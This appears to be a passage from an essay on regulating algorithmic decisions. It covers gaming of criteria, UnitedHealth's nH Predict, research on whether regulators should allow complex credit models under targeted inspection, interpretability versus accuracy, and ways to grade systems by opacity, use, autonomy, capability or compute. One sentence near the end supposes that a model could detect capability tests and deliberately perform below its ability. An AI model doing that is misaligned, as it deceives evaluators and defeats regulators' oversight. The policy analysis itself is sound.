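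Cofone says that gaming is a real danger only when people can change what the system measures, can do so easily, and don't become more deserving as a result. If a lender rewards years of punctual payment, an applicant who starts paying on time becomes a better borrower. But an applicant who moves money into her account the day before the lender checks the balance is gaming the system. So the lender has some reason to hide the balance check but very little reason to hide the payment rule.

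His main example is nH Predict, which a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", but a news investigation found that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the tool's predictions. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it introduced the tool.

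According to a lawsuit, fewer than one patient in 500 appealed a denial, but about nine in ten of the appealed denials were reversed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to fewer than 20 appeals and at most about 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the tool's overall error rate may have been lower than 90%. Still, those figures would have given a regulator good reason to investigate, and the company could have supplied them without revealing any code.

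Cofone would start with figures on how many people a system approves or refuses in each group and how its errors are distributed. If they look bad, the regulator can demand more. This works for a scorecard as well as for a neural network, and it would have shown the gap that the fairwashed list of rules concealed.

An opacity scale gives a company reason to tell the official who rates its model that the model is simple, and to tell a refused applicant who wants reasons that the model is too complex to explain. Requiring the company to report how many people it refuses also removes this temptation, because neither claim would excuse it from reporting.

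### When a limit on complexity costs too much

If an opacity scale makes complex models expensive enough, lenders will stop using them. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask when a regulator should want that. In their model, a lender and a regulator want somewhat different things, and the regulator can't take in the lender's whole algorithm. She has two options:

- She can allow only simple models, for instance a regression on five variables. She can then control the model completely.
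- She can allow a complex model but inspect a short summary of it. She fits a regression of the model's scores on five variables and requires the five coefficients to match those she would get from her own ideal model. The lender decides everything else.

With a simple model, she loses whatever five variables can't capture about her ideal model. With a complex one, she loses only the part of her disagreement with the lender that five variables can't reveal. Blattner and colleagues prove that, measured by squared error, she should allow the complex model when

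unexplained part of (lender's ideal − regulator's ideal) < unexplained part of (regulator's ideal)

Suppose her ideal model predicts each applicant's chance of repaying, and the best five-variable version typically differs from that prediction by 6 percentage points. If the lender disagrees with her mainly about how to treat people with second mortgages, her five variables might reveal nearly all of the disagreement, leaving a typical difference of 2 points. Because 2 is less than 6, she should allow the complex model. If they disagreed about hundreds of variables and a difference of 8 points remained, she should insist on the simple one.

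Sometimes the two sides agree about every applicant's risk and differ only in which groups of applicants they care about. Limiting the model's complexity then only does harm, at least with plenty of data, because it forces a trade-off between accuracy for some groups and accuracy for others that a flexible model can avoid.

What the regulator inspects also matters. Most explanation tools identify the variables that best summarise a model's behaviour. Blattner and colleagues show that the regulator does better by inspecting variables that reveal where the lender's aims differ from hers. If she is worried about race, she should look at the variables most closely related to race, even if others have more influence on the score.

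#### The results on credit data

They tried this on about 300,000 American credit files, with 518 variables for each borrower. The lender used boosted trees to predict each applicant's chance of repaying a credit card, and approved anyone at 85 percent or higher. The regulator wanted smaller differences between minority applicants and others.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Average squared error |
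|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no inspection | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general inspection | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted inspection | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Lender's choice of five-variable model | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's choice of five-variable model | 1.00 | 0.1142 |

Targeted inspection nearly removed the approval gap in the boosted trees, which still predicted better than either five-variable model. On these figures, a regulator who banned boosted trees would get less equal approvals and worse predictions.

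But five variables is a severe limit. A plain linear model with all 518 had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the uninspected trees. So about 85 percent of the accuracy the lender lost with its five-variable model came from dropping variables, and the rest from giving up the trees. The results held when Blattner and colleagues used ten or twenty variables for the inspection, but that still leaves out the obvious alternative, a linear model with perhaps 50 variables that a validator could question row by row.

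To close the gap through targeted inspection, the lender gave up much of the benefit of its complex model. The inspected trees had an error of 0.1031, the same as a regression that used only a commercial credit score.

In a second test, on risk, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict defaults in a downturn, while the lender put 80 percent of the weight on good times. Blattner and colleagues say that both sides prefer the inspected complex model, which is true if the alternative is the five-variable model the regulator would choose. But the lender's average error, by its own weights, is lower with the five-variable model it would choose for itself (0.123) than with the inspected complex model (0.131). A lender might therefore prefer a rule that only required simple models, although the regulator would do much worse under it.

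A real regulator would also need enough data and expertise to know the coefficients of her ideal model. The theory covers only the accuracy and fairness of predictions, and leaves out a refused applicant's interest in a rule she can read and dispute.

### Is accuracy really lost?

How much we lose by favouring readable models depends on how much worse they perform. Rudin says that for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of borrowers' debts and payments, there is often no significant difference in performance. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Her team improved accuracy more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data than it could by switching methods.

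The credit files largely support Rudin. A plain logistic regression on all 518 variables scored 0.863, and the best boosted trees scored 0.868. One of the two neural networks did worse than the regression. The gap between regression and trees was about ten times as large on the Taiwanese data, which Kanziga and colleagues scored on the same measure. One possible reason is that Blattner and colleagues prepared their variables carefully, for instance by flagging missing values. Rudin thinks this kind of work makes complex methods unnecessary.

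Yet the same files show a clear loss of accuracy with only five variables. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains this by distinguishing interpretability from sparsity (the use of very few features or rules). It accepts that very small models almost always lose accuracy but denies that interpretable models in general do. Whether these files show that interpretability reduces accuracy therefore depends largely on whether a regression with 518 rows counts as interpretable.

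The loss is much clearer for images and language. A scorecard cannot translate a letter or write a working program. In a 2012 contest to label photographs, a deep network built by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues left the right label out of its five best guesses 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry, which relied on features that people had designed.

Rudin concedes that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but says that developers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. For example, her group designed a network that identifies a bird by matching parts of its picture to similar parts of training pictures. A reviewer can see which training pictures the network matched, but still can't follow how its layers computed the similarity.

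An opacity scale therefore does little harm where a good readable model exists, but a lot where none does. A regulator who applied the same scale to lending and to cancer scans would ask hospitals to give up far more than banks.

#### Small companies

The cost of a review depends more on the model than on the number of customers, which supports Bathaee's worry about small companies. If validating a network costs $300,000, a bank that makes a million loans pays 30 cents per loan, while a new lender with 5,000 loans pays $60.

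A scale that exempts scorecards could also help the new lender by giving it a cheap way to enter the market. Requiring the same review for every method would be worse for the lender. Bathaee's worry is more serious for products that need an opaque model, because a small company that reads medical scans can't switch to a scorecard.

### Other ways to grade

Regulators can grade systems by their use, their autonomy, their capabilities, or the amount of computation used to train them, and each basis picks out different systems.

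| Basis | What it catches | What it misses | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Systems whose faults are hard to find by reading, and secret ones if secrecy counts | Readable systems that do great harm, such as Robodebt | High, because someone has to test what people understand |
| Use | Both Robodebt and COMPAS, if the law covers simple software | Harmful uses that nobody listed, and models with no single use | Usually low, although customers may find new uses |
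| Autonomy | Systems that act with little human review | Tools that people nominally control but nearly always obey | Low on paper, but much higher for actual practice |
| Capability | General models that could do damage in many settings | Crude systems with power over people | High, because testers must repeat their work for each new model |
| Compute | Very large models, even before anyone has tested them | Small models in dangerous uses, and efficient ones that need little training | Low, if the developer keeps honest records |

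Robodebt is a useful test of the table. It involved no training, so it would score zero on compute, and it could only divide and compare. TRT World reports that it ran with little to no human oversight, so grading by autonomy would have caught it. Grading by use would have caught it only if the law covered ordinary software, which a law limited to AI might not.

COMPAS and nH Predict show that a tool's formal role is a poor measure of its autonomy. A judge decides the sentence, and staff decided how long UnitedHealth would pay for care, so both tools appear only to advise. To find out whether people really make the decisions, a regulator would need to know how often they overrule the tool and what happens to them when they do. Personnel records could provide that information. In March 2026, the federal court in the UnitedHealth case ordered the company to produce employee performance records.

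Compute is much easier to verify, but a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold. Capability tests cost more but could catch that model, unless it detected the tests and performed below its ability.

Opacity is among the most expensive of these criteria to verify, since a proper test could take about 200 independent answers for each system. A regulator could save money by using the cheaper criteria to find the systems that matter, then testing only those for opacity. She would still have to check some of the other systems, since a new use or an unrecorded habit of following the tool's output wouldn't show up in the paperwork.
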